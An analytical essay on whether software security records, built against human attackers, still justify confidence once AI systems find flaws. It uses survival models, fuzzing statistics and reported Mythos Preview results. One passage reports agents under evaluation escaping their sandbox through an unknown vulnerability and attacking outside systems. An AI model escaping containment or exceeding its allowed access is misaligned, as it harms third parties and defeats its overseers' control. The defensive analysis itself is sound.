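# AI vulnerability discovery and the value of security records set against human attackers

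## What a security record is and why AI results call it into question

A security record is the history of attacks, audits and tests on a piece of software, including what they found. People rely on such records when they choose an operating system for a firewall, or a program to contain code they do not trust, because nobody can read a large program and be sure that it has no flaws. They reason informally that if many skilled people have tried to break the software and few have managed it, it is probably hard to break. Since 2024, AI systems have found serious flaws in software with good records, some of them decades old. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence, traces AI discoveries of unknown flaws in real software back to 2024, and discoveries without human intervention to the middle of 2025. It is therefore no longer clear how much a good record is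 worth against an AI attacker.

### The basic terms, with a video file as the example

Suppose somebody sends a video to a phone. The phone passes the file to a media library, shared code that turns the file's bytes into pictures and sound. The library reads lengths and counts from the file, and whoever made the file chose those numbers. If the library uses one of these numbers without checking it first, it may write data outside the memory it reserved for the video. This is a memory error. DigiconAsia's *US security agencies urge migration to memory safe programming* (2025) defines the class as errors in how software accesses or manages memory, and notes that they are especially common in C and C++, which have no built-in protection against them.

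A vulnerability is a flaw that lets the sender do something the phone's security rules should prevent. An exploit is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect, such as a specially built video that makes the phone run the sender's own code. A vulnerability is a zero-day if the library's developers do not know about it when somebody finds or uses it. Once it becomes public, it normally gets an entry in the CVE catalogue, which has one record for each vulnerability. The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that this lets professionals be sure they are discussing the same issue.

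How much the sender gains depends on what surrounds the library. Code that gets in through the video starts with only the rights of the program that opened it. Gaining more rights is called privilege escalation. An attacker who takes over the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, devices and permissions, usually controls the whole machine. If the library runs in a good sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, the attacker needs another vulnerability, in the sandbox or in the kernel underneath, to reach the rest of the phone.

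Something close to this happened in 2015 with Stagefright, the media library on Android phones. A single message might have been enough to run an attacker's code, according to Virus Bulletin's *Stagefright vulnerability leaves 950 million Android devices vulnerable to remote code execution* (2015). Joshua Drake, who researched the flaws at the security firm Zimperium, explained in eWEEK's *Android Stagefright Flaw Puts Hundreds of Millions of Users at Risk* that Android processed incoming videos automatically. He had found weaknesses by fuzzing, which means testing a program with many generated inputs and watching for crashes. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, cited press reports that an exploit gave access to at least the phone's audio and camera feeds and its external storage. Many older phones also ran the library with elevated system privileges, so an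 attacker who exploited it needed less further privilege escalation.

### How software earns a reputation for security

OpenBSD, a free operating system developed by volunteers, is the usual example of software with a good security record. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic says OpenBSD has a reputation as one of the most security-hardened operating systems in the world.

OpenBSD's reputation started with an audit. On its security page, the project describes a team of six to twelve people who have been going through every critical component, file by file, since the summer of 1996. They look for ordinary bugs and fix them without waiting for proof that anyone could exploit them. Some of those fixes turned out months later to have closed security holes. When a new class of flaw is found, the auditors go back over code they have already read. They fixed thousands of security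 issues in the first year or so, then found fewer and more obscure ones, which the project attributes to diminishing returns.

OpenBSD's home page sums up its security record with the slogan "Only two remote holes in the default install". The count reached two when the project reclassified a flaw in its handling of IPv6, the newer internet addressing protocol, as a security issue. OSNews described the record at that point as two remote exploits in ten years. The slogan is a narrow measure. The critical website isopenbsdsecu.re takes it to cover only flaws that let an outsider run code without logging in, and questions the omission of crashes, local privilege escalation, software outside the default install and undisclosed flaws. When the security firm Qualys reported authentication flaws in OpenBSD, Guninski (2019) remarked on a security mailing list that the home page still listed two holes.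 It still listed two in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let a remote attacker crash the system.

Two studies of OpenBSD give better tallies. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) counted 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years, 87 of which were already in the code when the period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, which is decent evidence that the auditing worked, but it took more than two and a half years for half of them to surface. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the count to 263 vulnerabilities between 1998 and 2020. The number per line of code fell with almost every release, and for most of the time it was about a tenth of the figure for the Firefox browser at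 the same age. Still, half of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than 477 days, and a tenth lasted more than 7.3 years. Well before AI systems started finding long-lived flaws in carefully audited code, researchers knew that such flaws existed.

Other projects have built their records differently. Mozilla runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws in Firefox, and Shi and colleagues credit it with a steep fall in the browser's vulnerability density after release. FFmpeg, a media library that nearly every large video service uses, has been a favourite target for fuzzing. Any widely used program also spends years exposed to real attackers, but this evidence is the hardest to use because attackers who fail seldom tell anyone.

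### The argument that old records are losing their value

The case against relying on such records has five steps:

1. A security record shows resistance to the attackers who tried.
2. Those attackers were people, working with the tools of their time.
3. AI systems now find flaws that those people missed.
4. So the record is weaker evidence about AI attackers than about human ones.
5. A sandbox that people trust on the strength of such a record may not hold a capable AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out tasks on a computer by itself.

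Premise 1 assumes that somebody has tried hard to find flaws, which is difficult to check. Ozment and Schechter point out that the rate of vulnerability reports depends on the searchers' effort and skill, but the reports do not record how many people looked, for how long, or how good they were. A decade with few reports may mean that the code is strong or that few people were interested in searching it. Shi and colleagues have the same concern about their comparison, since Firefox has more users than OpenBSD and probably attracts more searchers. The premise also assumes that people report the flaws they find. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, so a flaw that somebody keeps secret can stay out of the record for a long time.

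Premise 2 is true of most of the past. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, finding vulnerabilities was slow, manual and expensive work for skilled experts. Anthropic says many flaws went unnoticed for years because those experts were scarce. But the premise goes out of date as defenders adopt AI tools. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners over their code before they tried Mythos Preview. A security record that includes such searches already shows, in part, how the software holds up against AI.

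Premise 3 is true only if the flaws are real, people examined the code closely, and they missed the flaws because they lacked ability rather than attention. The evidence that the flaws are real is good. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings that they assessed. The best single example for the other two conditions is a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg. Anthropic says that automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem, so inattention is a poor explanation. The evidence from curl is less favorable. The model found one low-severity vulnerability there and produced four false positives, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Some of those tools were AI scanners, so the curl results are little help in judging how human review alone would have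 fared. They do show that a strong AI search can find almost nothing in a program that has already been searched well.

The inference to premise 4 depends on which flaws the AI systems find. If they find the same flaws as a good human researcher, only faster, then twenty years of human effort still count, and the problem is to work out how much AI effort they equal. Some evidence supports this reading. Epoch AI relays Mozilla's view that Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers but found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. It also relays an estimate from the security company Palo Alto Networks that current models did a year's worth of penetration testing (simulated attacks on its own systems) in under three weeks. But if some flaws are nearly invisible to people and easy for an AI system to find, no amount of human effort would tell us much about those flaws. The record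 keeps some value in either case, because no attacker, human or AI, can exploit a flaw that OpenBSD's auditors removed in 1997.

Premise 5 depends on the most conditions. Trust in the sandbox must rest on its record rather than on something independent, such as a mathematical proof. The agent must also attempt an escape, reach a vulnerability from inside, turn it into a working exploit with the time and tools available there, and get past any other barriers. At least one group of agents has escaped. Lbath and colleagues report that in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their environment and then attacked several systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. This incident supports the word "may" in the premise, but it is not enough to estimate how often a sandbox with a long record would fail.

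### More flaws, cheaper to find, or cheaper to exploit

The number of flaws in a piece of software, the effort needed to find them, and the effort needed to exploit them can each change independently, and news of an AI discovery often leaves it unclear which has changed.

A claim that software has more flaws than people thought needs a count of serious flaws to compare with an earlier expectation. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the model identified thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. But careful observers never believed that audited software was free of flaws. The statistical model that Ozment and Schechter fitted to OpenBSD implied that people had found about 68% of the original flaws by late 2005, which would leave roughly forty. The discovery of one very old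 flaw in 2026 is compatible with that estimate, but the discovery of a large number of serious ones would not be.

The cost of finding flaws can fall even if the number of flaws doesn't change. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with the 5 to 10 it usually finds in a month. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of the OpenBSD search that found the 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings, at under $20,000. Epoch AI is cautious about how much of the recent surge to credit to Mythos Preview in particular, because Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits and better-funded searches find more flaws. On a fixed budget, the model's advantage over earlier AI models is unclear. Epoch AI's explanation is that the earlier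 models were already very good at finding flaws, so this uncertainty doesn't support confidence based on human searches.

Exploiting a flaw is a separate task from finding it. Someone who finds a vulnerability usually demonstrates it with a proof of concept, an input that triggers the fault. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, stress that this proves only that the bug is reproducible or reachable. To do harm, an attacker typically has to turn the fault into control over what the program reads and writes in memory, and then into the ability to run code. Many flaws are never developed that far. Carlini and colleagues thought that the FFmpeg flaw would be challenging to exploit. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that runs simulated computers, called guests, and separates them from the host machine. The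 flaw allowed a hostile guest to write into the host's memory, but the model could not build a working exploit from it.

The public evidence of a sudden jump is clearest in exploit development. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Cheng and colleagues describe a test on 41 past vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, in which the model receives both the flaw and its fix, so it does not have to discover the flaw itself. V8 has its own sandbox, which separates the memory holding a web page's objects from the rest of the browser. Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code in the engine's process on 21 of the 41. The only other model to succeed did so on two, with the help of proprietary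 supporting software. This ability was restricted only briefly. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), came out four months after Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM 5.3 produced complete browser-engine exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

Easier exploitation would weaken a security record even if AI systems never found another new flaw. Any record includes flaws that developers have published and fixed, but many machines run without the fix for weeks or months. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox security patches, and that the slowest of 8 kernel exploits in the same set of tests took it about 5.7 hours. A record also includes flaws that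 somebody judged too minor to matter. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that current models were increasingly able to link low-severity vulnerabilities into a workable attack, so those judgements are no longer safe to rely on. This strengthens the case for OpenBSD's practice of fixing every bug without first asking whether anyone could exploit it.

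## How years without a successful attack support confidence, and when they stop doing so

### A model of surviving flaws

Suppose a program contains hidden flaws and people search it with steady effort. Flaw i has a discovery rate λᵢ, which is how many times per year, on average, those people would find it. If the rate stays constant, the probability that the flaw is still hidden after T years is exp(−λᵢT). A flaw with a rate of 1 a year has a 37% chance of staying hidden for one year and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of staying hidden for ten. A flaw with a rate of 0.01 a year has a 90% chance of staying hidden for ten years.

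Searching changes the mix of flaws as well as their number. People mostly find flaws with high discovery rates, and developers fix what they find, so after a long search most of the remaining flaws are ones that those particular people find hard to discover. The chance of a discovery in the coming year depends on the sum of the remaining flaws' discovery rates. When people have stopped finding flaws in a program, that sum is probably small, but the program can still have many flaws if each has a very low rate.

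Low discovery rates are realistic. Lbath and colleagues cite a yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7% for privately held zero-days, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.06. At that rate, a flaw has a 56% chance of staying hidden for another ten years.

For a real program, T has to measure effort rather than calendar time. Each flaw also has its own T, which starts when a developer writes the faulty code. A thirty-year-old project with a lot of new code has a short record for that code, even if machines test it constantly. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. The median time between introducing a bug and fixing it was 324 days, although developers typically fixed a bug within two days of detecting it.

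### A hundred flaws after ten years

A hypothetical program has 100 flaws and gets no new code. For the people who search it, 60 of the flaws each have a discovery rate of 1 a year, and the other 40 each have a rate of 0.01 a year. The table gives the averages the model predicts.

| | At release | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws left | 60 | 22 | 0.4 | 0.003 |
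| Hard flaws left | 40 | 39.6 | 38 | 36 |
| Finds per year at that point | 60 | 22 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

After ten years, almost none of the easy flaws remain, and people find a flaw roughly once every three years. Judged by the rate of discoveries, the program is more than 150 times better than at release, but the number of flaws has only fallen from 100 to 36.

The record justifies confidence against the people who have already been searching. But suppose a new searcher finds each of the remaining 36 flaws at a rate of 1 a week. Each flaw then has a 63% chance of being found in the first week, so the searcher finds about 23 of them that week and another 8 the next, even though the program hasn't changed. Those 36 flaws had hardly affected the program's record because the earlier searchers could hardly find them.

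### Rules that project the past forward

The simplest rule for learning from an unbroken run is Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century. Under this rule, an event that has happened s times in n trials has a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of happening in the next trial. After n weeks in which nobody has found a flaw, the chance that somebody finds one in the next week is therefore 1/(n + 2).

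Suppose that after the ten years in the example, people go another three years, or 156 weeks, without finding anything. This happens about a third of the time. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 158 (0.6%) chance of a find in the next week, which is close to the true chance in the model, 0.7%. But if the new searcher starts that week, it is practically certain to find something.

The rule fails here because its derivation requires every trial to have the same unknown probability of success. A new searcher changes that probability, so the 156 quiet weeks were trials with a different one. Laplace applied the rule to five thousand years of sunrises, but added that the odds of another were far greater for somebody who understood what regulates the days. With software, such understanding can also lower confidence, because anyone who knows that the searchers are about to change should stop relying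 on the count of quiet weeks.

Fuzzing provides far more trials than a count of years does, and a different estimate applies to it. In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme compares a fuzzing campaign to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest. Each input that the fuzzer generates is like an animal the ecologist catches, and the path the input takes through the program is its species. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next catch belongs to a new species as f₁/n, where n is the number of catches and f₁ is the number of species caught exactly once. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces the estimate through Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine. Böhme hypothesizes that the rare species already seen carry almost all the available information about the species not yet seen.

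Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, an image library used in many browsers, with the fuzzer AFL and a sanitizer, which is built into a test version of a program and reports memory errors as they happen. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, which gives an estimated probability of 7 in a million that the next input takes a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths, and the probability had dropped to about 8 in 10 million. At AFL's speed, that still meant a new path about every 15 minutes. No input had caused a crash. Since he counts a crashing path as a species of its own, the estimate is also an upper bound on the residual risk, his term for the chance that the next input exposes a memory error.

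People who certify software could use such an estimate. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recalls meeting with a company whose fuzzer was used to certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company's researchers decided when to stop mostly from experience. An older objection to such estimates is that software is discontinuous. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical loads and infer how it behaves in between, but two nearly identical inputs can send a program down unrelated paths. Böhme replies that the newer statistics do not assume continuity, and that typical programs do not resemble the artificial examples in which extrapolation fails.

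This is a reasonable answer as long as the fuzzer stays the same. Böhme notes that all his statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. In the certification case, he limits the guarantee to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. As an example of a flaw outside the guarantee, he describes one in an Android app that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never trigger it, and the estimated residual risk will be as small as if the flaw did not exist. Even when an input does trigger a flaw, the sanitizer may not recognize that kind of flaw.

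The assumption of an unchanging searcher can fail even within one fuzzing campaign. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps and mutates the inputs that reach new parts of the code, so the fuzzer gets better at finding a given error as it runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer adapts. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

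Good–Turing can also overestimate. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe a hypothetical program in which the hundredth input enters a long stretch of code for the first time. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate jumps to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Their alternative counts the inputs that reached at least one such piece instead of counting the pieces, and its median error is one-fifth as large. It also assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, but when they tested it on fuzzers that adapt, it was up to ten times more accurate than Good–Turing. These improvements apply only to the forecast for the fuzzer that is running, and give no information about flaws that only some other searcher could reach.

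### Why each further bug costs more

Much of the confidence in heavily tested software comes from seeing further testing find fewer and fewer bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly the returns diminish, using two popular fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines lets a fuzzer find the same known bugs in half the time, but finding one more bug in the same time can require doubling the machines, and each further bug can require doubling them again. They estimated the effect of adding machines by rescaling the time in single-machine campaigns, rather than by running thousands of machines. This method assumes that all the machines share their discoveries instantly, so finding a new bug should take even more machines in practice.

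In one illustration, Google runs a fuzzer on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need at least 250 million machines to find another five in a month. This is a strong reason to trust the defender's search against such an attacker.

The survival model explains this, with inputs in place of years. If p is the chance that one input triggers a given bug, the bug survives n inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−pn) when p is small. Böhme and Falk simulated programs in which the values of p spread over many orders of magnitude, with about the same number of bugs in each halving of p. Each doubling of effort then finds about the same number of new bugs. People who have already spent effort T therefore find new bugs at a rate of c/T, where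 c depends on how many bugs there are in each halving of p.

This law is an empirical regularity and can fail. For libxml2, a library that reads structured text files, the gain per doubling changed partway through a three-month campaign. In other programs, returns fell even faster than the law predicts. Lbath and colleagues note that it is an open question whether flaws in real programs ever run out.

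The rate of decline also depends on who is searching. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the discovery rate as a power law with an exponent α, where a higher α means a steeper decline and c/T corresponds to an α of 1. In experiments on various programs, simple fuzzers had an α between 2 and 4. The people who submitted reports to a bug bounty programme had an α of about 0.4 as a group. Searching ten times as long reduces the discovery rate to 1% of its earlier value at an α of 2, but only to 40% at an α of 0.4. A plausible reason for the difference is that people in a crowd use different methods, so a flaw that one person is very unlikely to find may be easy for another. The difference in α doesn't prove this, because a crowd can also grow and learn over the years.

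### A searcher that is only faster

If an AI system multiplies every λ by the same factor k, it finds the same flaws as people, in the same order on average, but faster. With a k of 52, it does a year of human work each week. If it starts on the example program after the program's ten years, it finds about 0.36 flaws in the first week, a rate of about one every three weeks.

An old security record gives less confidence against an AI system that searches faster than people. If the c/T law holds, a system that is k times faster finds flaws at a rate of kc/T, which is the rate people would achieve after only T/k years of search. Palo Alto Networks' estimate that current models did a year's penetration testing in under three weeks implies that k is at least 17. Twenty years of human search would then protect a program against such a model about as well as 14 months of human search would protect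 it against people. These figures are only illustrative, because Palo Alto Networks was testing its own systems rather than old, audited code.

Defenders can regain the lost confidence if they use the fast searcher first. After they have run it for T years and fixed what it found, an attacker with the same tool finds flaws at a rate of kc/(kT), or c/T, so the speed-up cancels out. In an older dispute over whether publishing source code makes software safer, Anderson similarly argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under quite reasonable assumptions, making attacks easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally.

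### A searcher that finds different flaws hard

The cancellation does not help a defender if people did the past searching and the attacker's rates of finding flaws have little to do with theirs. Suppose an attacker finds each flaw in the example at a rate of 1 a week, including the 40 that people find hard. Ten years of human search have removed 64 of this attacker's 100 targets, but the remaining 36 are no harder for it to find than those 64 were.

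| Finds in the first week | Program at release | After ten years of human search |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.2 | 0.007 |
| AI system 52 times faster than people | 38 | 0.36 |
| AI system with unrelated rates | 63 | 23 |

The ten years cut the faster system's first-week finds by about 99% and the other system's by 64%. A searcher that was good at finding exactly the flaws people struggle to find, and bad at finding the rest, would lose only about a tenth of its targets. The same reasoning applies when one AI model audits a sandbox that has to contain a stronger one.

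Researchers who work on fuzzing knew about this problem before AI systems entered the field. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of finding an individual bug isn't fixed. A fuzzer that knows the grammar of a file format, for example, can cover more code with a fraction of the computing power. Böhme and Falk agreed that when a search stops finding vulnerabilities, people need to develop smarter fuzzers rather than add machines. The exponential growth in computing power needed to find new bugs therefore protects a well-fuzzed program only until somebody builds a better fuzzer.

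### Evidence that would tell them apart

Finding many flaws in old software does not show whether a system is merely faster than people or differs from them in some other way. A system that was only faster could also find 23 flaws in the first week if it were 5,200 times faster than people. But it would find each easy flaw in under two hours on average, and testers could check that by giving it an old version of a program whose flaws are now known. If it takes a week to find both the flaws that people find in a year and those that people find in a century, speed alone does not explain its results.

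Language models may have read about the known flaws during training, so a fair version of this test uses flaws published after the model's training ended. It also needs a measure of how hard each flaw was for people to find. A flaw's age is a poor measure if hardly anybody looked at the code.

Another approach is to run the same system, with the same budget, on code that people have searched heavily and on comparable code that they have hardly searched. In the table above, the faster system finds about a hundred times as many flaws in the new program as in the old one, while the system with unrelated rates finds less than three times as many. This comparison can be made without knowing k in advance, but it requires two programs that started out with similar flaws, or an early and a late version of the same program. In 2018 Böhme urged researchers to do something close to this by measuring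 how far the search spaces of two fuzzers overlap.

There is only limited evidence on whether AI and people find different flaws hard to detect. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, while reports of severe flaws that had survived a decade or more in widely used code rose several-fold. We would expect this shift towards old flaws if AI finds different things hard, but also if people simply pointed fast tools at old code they had neglected. Mozilla's observation that Claude Mythos Preview found no entirely new classes of vulnerability is weak support for the second explanation, because a flaw of a familiar class can still be very hard for people to find if it depends on code in three distant files. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw shows that the model differs from the automated tests that missed it, but it is harder to say whether the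 model differs from a good human reader.

### Whether a quiet record reflects good design

One objection is that the worked example assumes its conclusion by putting 40 hard flaws into the program. Some software goes years without a successful attack because its developers wrote little code, wrote it carefully and left few mistakes in it. If only two flaws remain, an AI system can find at most two, however unusual its methods.

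This conclusion is consistent with the model, but it rests on a premise that a quiet record alone cannot establish. People would find flaws equally often in a program with 36 flaws, each found at a rate of 0.01 a year, and in one with 3,600 flaws, each found at a rate of 0.0001 a year. The new searcher, with a rate of one a week for each flaw, would find 23 flaws in the first program in its first week and almost 2,300 in the second.

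Years without a successful attack are good evidence against flaws that attackers could readily have found in that time, but almost no evidence against flaws that were much harder to find. Suppose a program is equally likely to have no flaws or 36, and ten years pass without anyone finding one. If each flaw had a 1% chance of being found each year, all 36 would stay hidden for a decade less than 3% of the time, so the probability that the program has no flaws rises from 50% to 97%. If each had only a 0.01% chance each year, a decade without a find is likely either way, and the probability rises only to 51%.

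The objection succeeds when there is a separate reason to believe that the hard flaws are absent too. A memory-safe language prevents most memory errors, including those that no person would ever have noticed. A mathematical proof that a program cannot do certain things also rules out hard flaws, as far as its assumptions hold. OpenBSD's repeat audits for each new class of flaw help too, because finding an easy flaw can lead to the removal of a hard one of the same kind. If someone starts out 90% confident for such reasons that a program has no flaws, a decade without a successful attack leaves them at least that confident, even if people could hardly ever find the flaws it might have. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the design. Other features of a program can reduce successful attacks by people without making it safer. Long, tedious and badly documented code makes human readers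 find flaws more slowly, but every flaw remains for an AI system that tedium does not slow down.

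## The precedent of coverage-guided fuzzing

Coverage-guided fuzzing, an automated search for bugs that isn't limited by human patience, came into wide use in the 2010s and found flaws in a lot of code that people had trusted for years. Anthropic's researchers cite it as a reason to expect that AI search will eventually help defenders more than attackers.

### How a fuzzer searches

A fuzzer reaches a program through a harness, a small program that developers write to feed the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the code. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual harness as a function that receives a string of bytes, turns it into the kind of data the program expects, and calls the program. In an example from *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), the harness for the image library libpng loads the bytes as a PNG file.

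Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, write the search out as a loop:

1. Somebody supplies seed inputs, such as a few small valid images, and these form the starting pool.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from the pool and mutates it, for instance by flipping a bit or adding one to a byte.
3. It runs the program on the mutated input. The test version of the program contains instrumentation, extra instructions that record which parts of the code run.
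4. If the run produces an error, the fuzzer reports the error and saves the input.
5. If there is no error but the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. It discards everything else and goes back to step 2.

Step 4 depends on noticing the error. A program that reads one byte past the end of an array often keeps running normally, so fuzzing relies on sanitizers to detect such errors. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the common ones. AddressSanitizer detects accesses outside the bounds of a memory block and uses of memory the program has already released. MemorySanitizer detects reads of memory the program never initialized, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects faults such as integer overflows.

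### A parser with a four-byte header

Suppose a parser accepts a file only if the first four bytes match a fixed header, and it checks them one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random file has a 1 in 256⁴ chance of passing, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. At 1,000 files a second, blind random testing takes about 50 days on average to get past the header, and until then it tests only the header check.

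Suppose a parser checks a four-byte input one byte at a time, and a coverage-guided fuzzer starts from a seed in which every byte is wrong. On each try, the fuzzer picks an input from its pool at random and gives one randomly chosen byte a random value. It picks the first byte a quarter of the time and gives it the right value 1 time in 256, so it gets the first byte right once in 1,024 tries on average. The parser then runs the code that checks the second byte. No earlier input reached that code, so the fuzzer keeps this one and can build on it.

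| Correct bytes so far | Inputs in the pool | Average tries to get the next byte |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 3 | 3,072 |
| 3 | 4 | 4,096 |

The number of tries increases because the fuzzer wastes more of them on older inputs as the pool grows. The total is 10,240 tries, which take about ten seconds. With a five-byte header, the fuzzer would need about 19 seconds, and blind testing would need about 35 years.

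*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), a blog post by AFL's creator, describes a similar experiment on a real program. The target was a JPEG decoder, and his only seed was a text file containing the word "hello", which the decoder rejected because of its first two bytes. He was surprised that the experiment worked.

If the parser instead compares all four bytes in a single step, an input with three correct bytes runs the same code as an input with none, so the fuzzer doesn't keep it to build on and does no better than blind testing. People get around this by supplying a seed with a valid header, or a dictionary of strings that the fuzzer can insert whole.

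### From Unix utilities to kernels

According to the thesis *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), programmers were testing with random inputs as early as the 1950s, when programs ran from punch cards. The word "fuzz" comes from a 1990 study in which the computer scientist Barton Miller and his colleagues fed random characters to Unix utilities. More than 24% of the 88 programs they tested crashed, Kato and colleagues report.

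Miller's tests had no feedback. In 2007 the security researcher Tavis Ormandy used coverage to choose the most useful test cases from a large collection, then used those as starting points for fuzzing. This work was the main inspiration for AFL, according to the *Historical Notes* in the documentation of AFL++, AFL's successor. Michał Zalewski released AFL in 2013, and it ran on many programs with little preparation. *Registered Report* (2022) describes how fuzzing research came to concentrate on improving AFL.

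Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016, and it is free for projects to use. The service builds each project once a day by default, fuzzes it on many machines, and gives the developers an input that triggers each bug. By May 2025 it had helped them find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs, according to Görz and colleagues. Kato and colleagues counted 1,320 projects in the service in August 2025.

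The kernel fuzzer syzkaller generates random test programs and runs them on the kernel under test. Google's syzbot service has used it to fuzz Linux continuously since 2017. Ding and Le Goues cite a study of 2,269 bugs that syzbot found in Linux and three other systems, including OpenBSD. Developers took a median of 38 days to fix the Linux bugs and less than 20 days for the others.

### Which reputations suffered

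Many of the bugs AFL found were in libraries that read images, video and documents, including FFmpeg and Android's Stagefright. But people also used it to find bugs in projects whose main selling point is security, such as OpenSSH, GnuPG, Tor and the OpenBSD kernel. In *american fuzzy lop*, Zalewski credits fuzzing with the vast majority of the remote code execution and privilege escalation bugs found in security-critical software up to that time, though as AFL's author he is not a neutral judge.

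OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, is probably the clearest case of software whose security record made it seem better checked than it was. Its Heartbleed flaw could leak a server's private keys and went unfixed for two years. Ding and Le Goues note that Heartbleed has since become a demonstration bug for fuzzers. OpenBSD's reputation for security, by contrast, held up well enough after fuzzing that Anthropic repeated it in 2026.

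Fuzzing could still find bugs in a program that had already been fuzzed. The Fuzzing Project describes a simple attempt on ImageMagick, an image converter that other people had fuzzed more thoroughly. The tester converted a picture of a few pixels into every format that ImageMagick could both read and write, then used the resulting files as seeds for AFL, which found two memory errors.

### How fast the backlog shrank

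OSS-Fuzz's records suggest that a new search method finds many of the old bugs early. *Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (Zhu and Böhme, 2021) found that a newly added project usually gets 2 to 3 bug reports a day at first, then 3 to 4 a week. Zhu and Böhme call a bug a regression if they can identify the code change that introduced it. The chance that a report concerns a regression rises from 20% for a project's first bug to 92% after a few hundred reports.

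These figures give a rough estimate of how fast the stock of old bugs fell. If 80% of the reports in the initial burst were about old bugs, a project received around 14 of those a week. Later, when old bugs made up 8% of 3 to 4 weekly reports, it received one every three or four weeks. That is about a fifty-fold drop, although the 80% strictly applies only to the first bug and is probably too high for the burst as a whole. The drop resembles the loss of easy flaws in the earlier example program, and for the same reason it is weak evidence about bugs that the fuzzers can hardly reach.

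Zhu and Böhme classed 77% of 23,000 bugs as regressions, so most of the bugs that continuous fuzzing now finds are newly introduced. Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs in 316 projects and found that the fuzzers detected most identified regressions within a week, with a median of 5 days. When developers fixed a bug, they took a median of another 5.3 days.

These numbers seem to conflict with the median of 324 days between a bug's introduction and its fix that Kato and colleagues cite from another study of the same service. Part of the difference may come from how researchers date a bug. Ding and Le Goues used the date that OSS-Fuzz's software assigns after searching earlier versions for the first one that crashes. This method works best for bugs introduced after the project joined the service. The short median is therefore good evidence of how quickly fuzzers catch an easy new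 mistake, but not of the age of all the bugs they find.

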